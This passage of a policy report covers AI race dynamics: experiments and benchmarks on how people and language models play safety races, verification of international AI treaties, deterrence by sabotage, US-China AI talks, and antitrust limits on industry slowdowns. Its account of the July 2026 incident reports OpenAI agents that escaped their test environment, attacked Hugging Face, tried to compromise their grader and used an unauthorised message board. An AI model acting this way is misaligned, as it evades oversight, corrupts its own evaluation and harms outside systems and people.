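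The participants were also not executives or ministers. Their average age was about 28, and 44 per cent were South African. Each pair of strangers played a single race for at most a few pounds. Company heads who are careless may face resignations, a regulator, or a rival who remembers. They may also have reached their positions partly because they were willing to take risks. These differences could make them more or less careful than the participants, so we can infer little about AI companies from the percentages. Imitation of a rival is more likely to carry over, since people also tend to reciprocate in many experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

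### Language models in the same race

Companies and governments increasingly use AI systems to advise them and act for them, so how these systems behave in a race matters too. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with the human participants in the two-player race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

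People and Claude Opus 5 played more differently than their averages suggest. The researchers sorted the players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns. They found all eleven among people, but only two across all of Claude Opus 5's games. The model chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when the risk was high. This policy is extreme, but not unreasonable given the payoffs worked out above.

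The comparison somewhat exaggerates how little the models' behaviour varies. The researchers compared 60 players run on the same model with 340 different people, who would naturally vary more. One person who played the race 60 times might be just as predictable. Still, if many companies used the same model to make decisions, those decisions would probably be more alike than if human managers made them.

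When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of as very cautious, the rate of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played. A language model's caution in this game therefore depends more on its instructions than on any stable preference, and a company that wanted its AI agent to race could probably get it to do so by changing the prompt.

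Pham and colleagues also warn that a model can choose a valid move without understanding the game. They tested a separate, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of questions about how a move changed the state of the race and 17 per cent of questions about expected payoffs. More capable models may do much better, but the researchers did not give this test to the seven models in their main comparison.

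The share of Unsafe choices showed no clear trend as the number of players increased. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 per cent. These results do not isolate the effect of more competitors, because the payoffs also change with the number of players. Under the formula above, when everyone chooses Safe, each player gains 1 point per round in a two-player game but loses 0.2 in a five-player game.

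### Language models in dangerous situations

The race uses a single set of rules, whereas *GT-HarmBench* tests models in six games. For the benchmark, GPT-5.1 turned entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each with the payoffs of one of these games. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. The benchmark covers 15 models from 2025 or earlier, and in the main test each model played against a copy of itself. On average, the models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 per cent of cases.

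| Game | Scenarios | Best joint outcome, average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2% and 98% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36% and 92% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 20% and 85% |
| Coordination (the players only need to match) | 180 | 80% | 50% and 92% |
| Battle of the sexes (they want to match but prefer different options) | 141 | 47% | 23% and 68% |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% | 96% and 100% |

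In the prisoner's dilemma, Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest score and Claude 4.5 Opus the highest. A model that does well in one game may do badly in another. Gemini 3 Flash reached the best joint outcome in only 18 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas but in 85 per cent of stag hunts, as one would expect of a self-interested player that trusts its partner. GPT-5.2 reached it in 59 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas but only 31 per cent of stag hunts. It often cooperated when defecting would have been better for it, yet it usually took the safe option when mutual cooperation would have been best for both players. An adviser that behaved this way could miss an agreement that would benefit everyone.

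The models' choices also depended on how the game was presented. Adding numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken stories lowered the share of best joint outcomes by about 11 percentage points. When the prisoner's dilemmas had only numbers and no story, the models defected about nine times in ten. A crisis simulation that used such a model could therefore turn out peaceful or hostile depending on how the prompt described the crisis.

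In other tests, the models were told that they could exchange messages, sign contracts or follow a mediator's recommendations. The mediator helped most, raising the share of best joint outcomes by an average of 31 percentage points across six models. In chicken, however, the share of games that ended in a crash rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts. Models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight on.

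A language model's choices in these stories are poor evidence about how ministers would behave, because a bad choice has no consequences for the model, and it has no voters, shareholders or past dealings with its opponent. The choices are better evidence about the advice a minister might get from an AI system, but the newest models may give different advice.

### Role-play with experienced people

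Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise designed for present and future decision-makers. Players form teams that represent governments and AI companies, and they negotiate, invest in research and respond to crises as AI advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2025), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and co-authors, describes the exercise and draws on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years.

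According to the facilitators, races between teams tended to make the situation unstable. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble maintaining them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

These exercises are closer to real politics than the laboratory games because the players talk face to face, deal with each other repeatedly and can trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. But the exercises have no comparison groups, and the facilitators who ran them also identified the patterns. Players who come to a workshop on the dangers of an AI race may expect a race and act accordingly, and nobody loses a job when a company loses in the game. The games also took place before the events of 2025 and 2026, so they show how informed people imagined an AI race before they had seen much of one.

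## Commitment, verification and deterrence between states

Real governments, like the teams in Intelligence Rising, often struggle to keep the agreements they reach. One cause is mistrust, or doubt about what the other side wants. Another is the commitment problem, which is that a promise is hard to believe when the side making it will later gain by breaking it. This problem can remain even when each side knows the other is sincere.

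Suppose states A and B agree to stop training larger AI models. If A broke the agreement this year, it would lose 1 unit on balance, because it depends on trade with B. In three years A will have its own chip industry, and breaking the agreement will then gain it 3 units. Even if B's spies have established that A sincerely intends to comply, B has no reason to expect A to comply in three years, and B may prefer to race now, while A is weak. Learning more about A's present intentions would not help B, so the agreement needs something that changes A's payoff three years from now, such as a penalty that A cannot escape.

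In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. The Russian government of the time may have meant to keep its promise, but a later one seized Crimea in 2014, long after the weapons were gone.

### When cheating does not pay

Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating, *p* the probability that others detect it, and *L* the loss it then suffers, for instance from sanctions. If the state keeps its gain even when caught, cheating does not pay when

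*pL* > *G*.

With a gain of 3 and a loss of 10, the probability of detection must exceed 30 per cent. If detection also wipes out the gain, perhaps because inspectors shut down the secret project, 3/13, or about 23 per cent, is enough.

Delay makes deterrence harder. Suppose each month of secret training adds 1 unit to the gain, so a gain of 3 represents three months' work.

| Months before others can detect the cheating | Gain | Probability of detection needed |
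|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | above 10% |
| 3 | 3 | above 30% |
| 6 | 6 | above 60% |
| 10 or more | 10 or more | none is high enough |

For the same reason, a longer deployment lag increased the gain from secret acceleration in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, sets targets for the speed of detection as well as its probability. It aims to detect within a month if a state diverts enough ready-to-use uranium or plutonium for one bomb.

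False alarms make cheating even harder to deter. If a state that complies has a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly punished, it loses 0.5 on average, and the probability of detecting a real cheat must exceed 35 per cent, rather than 30, for deterrence to work.

The loss a violator would suffer if detected is also uncertain. In *After Detection – What?* (1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that a would-be violator worries less about being seen than about what the other side will do next, and that democracies may find reasons to do little. If the injured states respond only half the time, the average loss falls from 10 to 5, and the probability of detection needed in the example doubles to 60 per cent. They must also respond before the violator gains a decisive advantage, because after that they could no longer punish it.

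### What inspectors could check

No method has to pass the 30 per cent mark alone, because three independent methods that each detect cheating 15 per cent of the time will together detect it 39 per cent of the time. Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) rely on this kind of redundancy in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI development. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. They think states could eventually verify compliance this way, but they warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the tools. An undeclared data centre would escape several of these approaches at once, so their chances of success are not fully independent.

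| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location and counts | Chips that have moved or are missing from a register | Who owns how much computing power | Basic location checks exist; a complete register does not |
| Data-centre power | Large undeclared sites | Size and position of sites, much of which satellites show anyway | In use, but blind to small sites |
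| Training workloads | Training runs that break a limit | Potentially the model, its data and its code | Mostly research prototypes |
| On-site inspection | Hidden chips, altered equipment, false records | Hardware, layout and security arrangements | Decades of practice with weapons, none between states for frontier AI |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects, including research that needs few chips | Whatever the informant knows | Some national legal protection, little across borders |

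Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described a way to check a chip's location in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This method can show that a chip is in the wrong country, but not which building it is in. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has begun to use location checks commercially. It announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

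Counting chips is harder, as American experience with export controls shows. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Official approvals, by contrast, can overstate how many chips have arrived. Lau and colleagues report that the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Chinese developers could rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres until the department moved to close the loophole on 16 November.

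Power use reveals the largest projects. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power. A cluster of 100,000 therefore needs about 140 megawatts, along with substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. A cluster of 1,000 needs only 1.4 megawatts, no more than an ordinary factory, but it can still complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in 29 days if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

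Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes an audit to find out what chips are doing. The chips save occasional snapshots of the model during training, and the developer records the data and settings it used. Inspectors then pick stretches of the run at random, repeat them and compare the results with the snapshots. If the developer has falsified 5 per cent of the record, checking 60 random stretches will expose the falsification about 95 per cent of the time.

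The audit catches false records only for chips that inspectors know about. Small rounding differences can also make an honestly reported training run hard to repeat exactly, and anyone who repeats it needs the model and the data. The two sides could repeat the run inside a facility that both of them guard, but they would have to trust its hardware. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error, and much of the training run consists of the model generating answers. It does the same for customers, so power and network traffic may not distinguish training from ordinary use.

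Inspectors on site can open cabinets, compare serial numbers and check that nobody has bypassed a monitoring device. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on "managed access" offer a model for protecting secrets during such visits. A state may cover sensitive equipment or log off its computers if it makes a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. Evaluators placed inside AI companies could do some of this work, but a rival government would have to trust them.

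Whistleblowers may be the best source on projects that inspectors don't know exist. If a secret project employs 200 people and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 33 per cent chance that at least one will, just above the threshold in the example. With 20 employees, the chance is 4 per cent. Automating AI research could therefore make projects easier to hide by reducing the number of people they need. People who inform on their own government also risk severe punishment. Mordechai Vanunu, who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme in 1986, spent 18 years in prison.

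### Better algorithms and the comparison with nuclear weapons

Most of these methods track computing power, on the assumption that dangerous systems need a lot of it. Better algorithms make that assumption less reliable. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a treaty meant to hold capability constant would have to cut its limit to an eighth within two years, for example from 8 × 10²⁴ operations to 10²⁴, and inspectors would have to find clusters of 125 chips instead of 1,000.

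The trend might slow under a treaty, because researchers use large amounts of computing power to discover and test new algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that most of the gains came from innovations that help large models much more than small ones. If so, developers limited to small models would make slower progress than the eight-month figure implies. But past researchers were mostly trying to improve large models, and a state that could use only small ones would have a strong reason to look for different methods.

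Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons, partly because the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls by an estimated eightfold every two years. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and better bomb designs have not reduced that amount at anything like the same rate. Enriching uranium also takes specialised plants, and hardly anyone needs weapons-grade uranium, whereas chips have millions of legitimate users. Dismantling a warhead removes it from a state's arsenal, but a state that closes a data centre can keep a copy of the trained model on a few hard drives.

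A treaty could monitor the production of advanced AI chips much as the IAEA monitors uranium enrichment, because only a few companies can make these chips or the machines that print them. The first Soviet-American arms agreements relied on satellites for verification, and inspections came later. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but these stopped during the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The inspectors lost access even though their methods had not failed.

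An agreement on AI without inspections would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no verification system. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for nearly two decades.

### Treaties that limit training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, has drafted one of the most detailed treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Aaron Scher and colleagues in November 2025, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². People could keep using existing AI systems. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4, released in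 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the limit is far below what developers already use.

States would also have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The threshold is so low because, at the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to complete a forbidden run, while 1,000 undeclared chips would need a month. To deal with better algorithms, the draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

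The research ban is the part of the plan most open to criticism. Inspectors can count chips, but a few people working on a new idea leave little to inspect. Governments would have to monitor researchers, and officials could abuse that power. Baker and colleagues likewise warn that verification needs safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power. Critics can also object that the treaty would give up medical and scientific benefits to avoid a danger that many experts consider unlikely.

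A deeper disagreement concerns *G*. MIRI's researchers think that a state which secretly built superintelligence would destroy itself along with everyone else, so its true gain would be hugely negative. A government that agreed would need little deterring. But a government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance would see a gain larger than any likely penalty, and even certain detection might not stop it unless other states could halt the project in time. The treaty is therefore easiest to enforce among governments that already believe superintelligence would destroy them. For other governments, enforcement depends heavily on detecting violations early.

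MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. American policy in late 2026 supports that assessment. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, rejected any "globalist scheme of control" after the September summit with China. A ban has some support in Congress. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

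### Agreements that bind only if others join

A state willing to hold back may refuse to sign a treaty first because it fears being the only one to sign. A treaty can remove this fear by taking effect only after certain other states have joined. In the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier example, where each side gets 4 if both are careful and 2 if both race, signing such a treaty can help A and cannot hurt it. If B does not sign, the treaty never takes effect, both race, and A gets the 2 it would have had anyway. If B also signs and the treaty is enforceable, each gets 4.

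A conditional treaty solves the problem of who goes first, but its condition protects a state only until the treaty begins. After that, A still gets 5 by racing while B is careful, so the commitment problem remains and the detection condition must still hold.

Strict ratification requirements also give power to states that refuse to join. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and 30 years later it still has not. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer needed only 11 ratifications, provided those countries accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made joining more attractive as membership grew.

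An AI treaty could copy this design by requiring the few states with frontier developers to join and denying advanced chips to the rest. The threat would work best while few countries can make such chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was building its own chip industry but was probably many years behind. If he is right, the threat will stay effective for some time, although using chips as leverage in ordinary trade disputes gives other countries a reason to end their dependence sooner.

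### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) think states can restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), a name modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no state tries to dominate the world through AI because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think major powers are already in roughly this situation. They want to stabilise it by making the steps of escalation clear, building data centres away from cities and giving rivals more insight into what the projects are for.

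The proposal avoids one weakness of treaties, because a state that fears for its survival needs no outside authority to make it act. Its threat is harder to make credible than it looks, however. Suppose a rival's success would cost a state 50. Sabotage costs 5 and works 80 per cent of the time, but it has a probability *r* of starting a war that costs 200. If the rival's project would otherwise succeed with probability *q*, sabotage is worthwhile when

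0.8 × 50*q* > 5 + 200*r*.

The state should attack if the risk of war is below 15.5 per cent when *q* = 0.9, but only if it is below 1.5 per cent when *q* = 0.2. A rational state will therefore put off dangerous forms of sabotage until it is fairly sure that the project is about to succeed, and a rival that knows this can make a lot of progress before it has to worry about such sabotage.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are poor indicators of capability, that an algorithmic breakthrough may leave no visible trace, and that the final advances could come too fast for anyone to respond. A state could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. More spying would make both errors less likely, but it might alarm the other side. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect espionage to reveal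 a good deal because security at AI companies is weak. That may be true now, but a government that expected sabotage would have good reason to improve security or put its data centres underground.

Other critics worry more about escalation. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the nuclear analogy in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM it strikes first, against something its rival may be entitled to build, based on a guess about the future. If the rival has nuclear weapons, bombing its data centres could start the war that the policy was meant to prevent.

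Deterrence also requires restraint from the state that makes the threat. As Schelling pointed out, "one more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will keep him safe. Every large data centre serves ordinary customers as well as research, so a state that holds back from superintelligence may still look threatening. If it expects sabotage either way, it has no reason to hold back. MAIM therefore needs much of what a treaty would need, including an agreed line between acceptable and unacceptable projects and some way to see who has crossed it.

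### What the United States and China have agreed

The two leading AI powers have agreed to far less than any of these proposals. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The talks left out American controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Five days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. Before the summit, President Trump had said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of keeping it under human control (Khaleej Times, 2026, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*).

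The two governments describe the arrangement differently. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, kept the usual term. China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead the dialogue and had already held a first session (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). China's foreign ministry presented the talks as a path towards global governance centred on the United Nations (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Kratsios had ruled out this form of governance.

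The White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was more definite. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

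In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia had said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health portal. Triolo added that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing those reports. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the countries allow.

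Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Exchanging methods could help with verification later, since inspectors need agreed tests, but it does not oblige either government to test anything.

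Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention military AI.

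Bessent's statements leave the scope of the understanding unclear. In the same interview, he spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes and of a ban on autonomy in "major military actions". The second would allow much more autonomy. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. It also cites a narrower agreement from November 2024, in which President Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

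On the public record, the two governments have committed to talking and to setting up a channel for incidents. Neither has accepted a limit on training, chips or deployment, or agreed to inspections or penalties. The rivalry over chips continued throughout, and the Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

The channel may still be useful because it addresses misunderstanding, where enforcement matters less. If an American company's AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power grid, both governments would want Beijing to know that Washington had not ordered it. But a channel does not oblige anyone to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Reporting an incident also reveals something about a country's systems and their weaknesses,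 and Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

The understanding on military AI faces an almost pure commitment problem. Both leaders may sincerely want humans to decide. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their adversaries, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The gain from removing the human would therefore be greatest in a war, when the threat of sanctions or a broken agreement would matter least. Violations would also be hard to detect, since a satellite can photograph a missile launch but can't show whether a person approved it.

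## Agreements among AI companies and the law against collusion

Two governments may lawfully agree to slow AI development, but two American companies that did the same might be breaking the law. This is because a pact to slow down for safety has the same form as a cartel, in which competitors agree to produce less so that they can charge more.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier worked example, mutual care pays each developer 4, mutual racing pays 2, and racing alone pays 5. Replace "is careful" with "keeps its price high" and "races" with "cuts its price", and every number can stay the same. Either way, the companies gain 4 between them by cooperating. The payoffs leave out everybody else. Suppose slower development costs customers 6, because better products reach them later, but lowers the probability of a disaster that would cost the public 1,000 by *p*. The agreement then benefits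 society as a whole if

4 + 1,000*p* > 6, which means *p* > 0.002.

In a pure cartel, *p* is zero, so the companies gain 4 and their customers lose 6. The companies would sign in either case, so the fact that they want an agreement is not evidence that it would make anyone safer.

Both kinds of agreement also need the same kind of monitoring. George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that a cartel's main problem is catching members who secretly cut their prices. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model similarly have to catch rivals that secretly accelerate.

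### Four kinds of promise

| Promise | Example | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pledge: a company restrains itself whatever others do | Anthropic's decision to delay training a model in November 2026 | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Conditional pledge: a company will restrain itself if its rivals do | Demis Hassabis's remark that he would support a pause if every competitor paused | Uncertain, because a public offer can count as an invitation to collude |
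| Shared standard: companies adopt the same tests or safeguards, but each sets its own timetable | Independent audits of frontier models | Usually lawful if the standard is open and does not serve to exclude rivals |
| Agreement on pace: companies promise each other to develop more slowly | A joint limit on computing power for training | Possibly illegal whatever its purpose |

Companies have faced antitrust action over public offers before. In 2004 the head of Valassis, an American publisher of newspaper coupons, told stock analysts the terms on which his company would raise its prices and stop competing with its only rival for customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled the case in 2006.

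An agreement among companies on how fast to develop AI would do the most to protect a careful company from rivals who race, but it also carries the greatest legal risk. A unilateral pledge is legally safe but does not provide that protection, so it matters whether companies ever keep such pledges.

### Has any company slowed down alone?

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a unilateral pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is strong evidence that no company will slow down alone, since a company known for caution withdrew a written promise with its rivals in mind.

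OpenAI did pause some of its work alone that summer, but only after an accident. In July 2026 it was testing how well AI agents could exploit security flaws when about 1,200 of them escaped from their isolated environment. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 95 per cent ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure. They also tried to compromise the system that was grading them and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, slowed its other development and interrupted work on its next model, Astra.

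OpenAI paused training without waiting for its rivals to stop too, which disproves the claim that no company will ever slow down alone. But according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks, and the company released Astra in September. A company that has just lost control of its system faces lawsuits, investigations and perhaps a second break-in, so a short pause may have been in OpenAI's own interest. The pause is therefore weak evidence that a company would slow down to protect the public when its own business was not at risk.

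Many people inside the companies feel unable to slow down. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition to Washington, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race and that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place (Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026)). These statements show what insiders expect of rivals, but not how much a company would lose by slowing down.

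On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive proposed a way out. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
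3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step regardless of what others did. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large American banks. Fudenberg and Koh's model also supports this kind of openness.

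Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same within two and a half hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk had already written "Dario is right", and that Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction that evening. Altman's quick reply fits what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in it. This needs no agreement, so it carries little legal risk. However, evaluators barely slow a company down, so their acceptance does not show that rivals would also copy a practice that caused a serious delay. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier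 Essay* that a leading company which sets an example on safety also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

On 29 September, Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The accord is voluntary and relies mainly on measures such as internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). It most resembles a shared standard with no enforcer, and it gives little indication of whether anyone will slow down.

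The best counterexample came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security and was moving more than 100 other employees, though it continued smaller research projects during the delay (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)).

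Outsiders cannot easily check this. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Its author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic still sold new products despite the delay, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November.

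Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research until 14 days after training it. At the same time, Amodei asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Anthropic is thus willing to slow down alone, but not by as much as it thinks wise unless the law binds its competitors too. The gap between the two waiting periods roughly indicates how much safety is lost because the companies cannot rely on each other.

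### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harm to it.

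Holland & Knight thinks the legality of a pacing agreement would depend on which of these tests a court applied. A court might treat a bare promise to develop more slowly as a restriction of output, and then almost no safety argument could make it lawful. It would view a promise to invest jointly in safety research very differently if each company set its own timetable.

The leading case on safety as a defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work that would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a defendant could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

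AI companies could hardly distinguish their case from that of engineers by arguing that an AI catastrophe would harm people who never bought their products, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer. They would do better to argue that an agreement improves competition. For instance, a common test would let customers compare models on safety, so companies could compete on it. This argument works for shared standards but is much harder to apply to a joint slowdown.

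Informal government approval offers little protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies said that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that even tacit approval by officials would not have made it legal. Signing an accord at the White House therefore does not exempt companies from the Sherman Act. Companies are much safer when they lobby together for a law, because the Court has held since 1961 that this does not violate the act, even if the law would hurt competitors.

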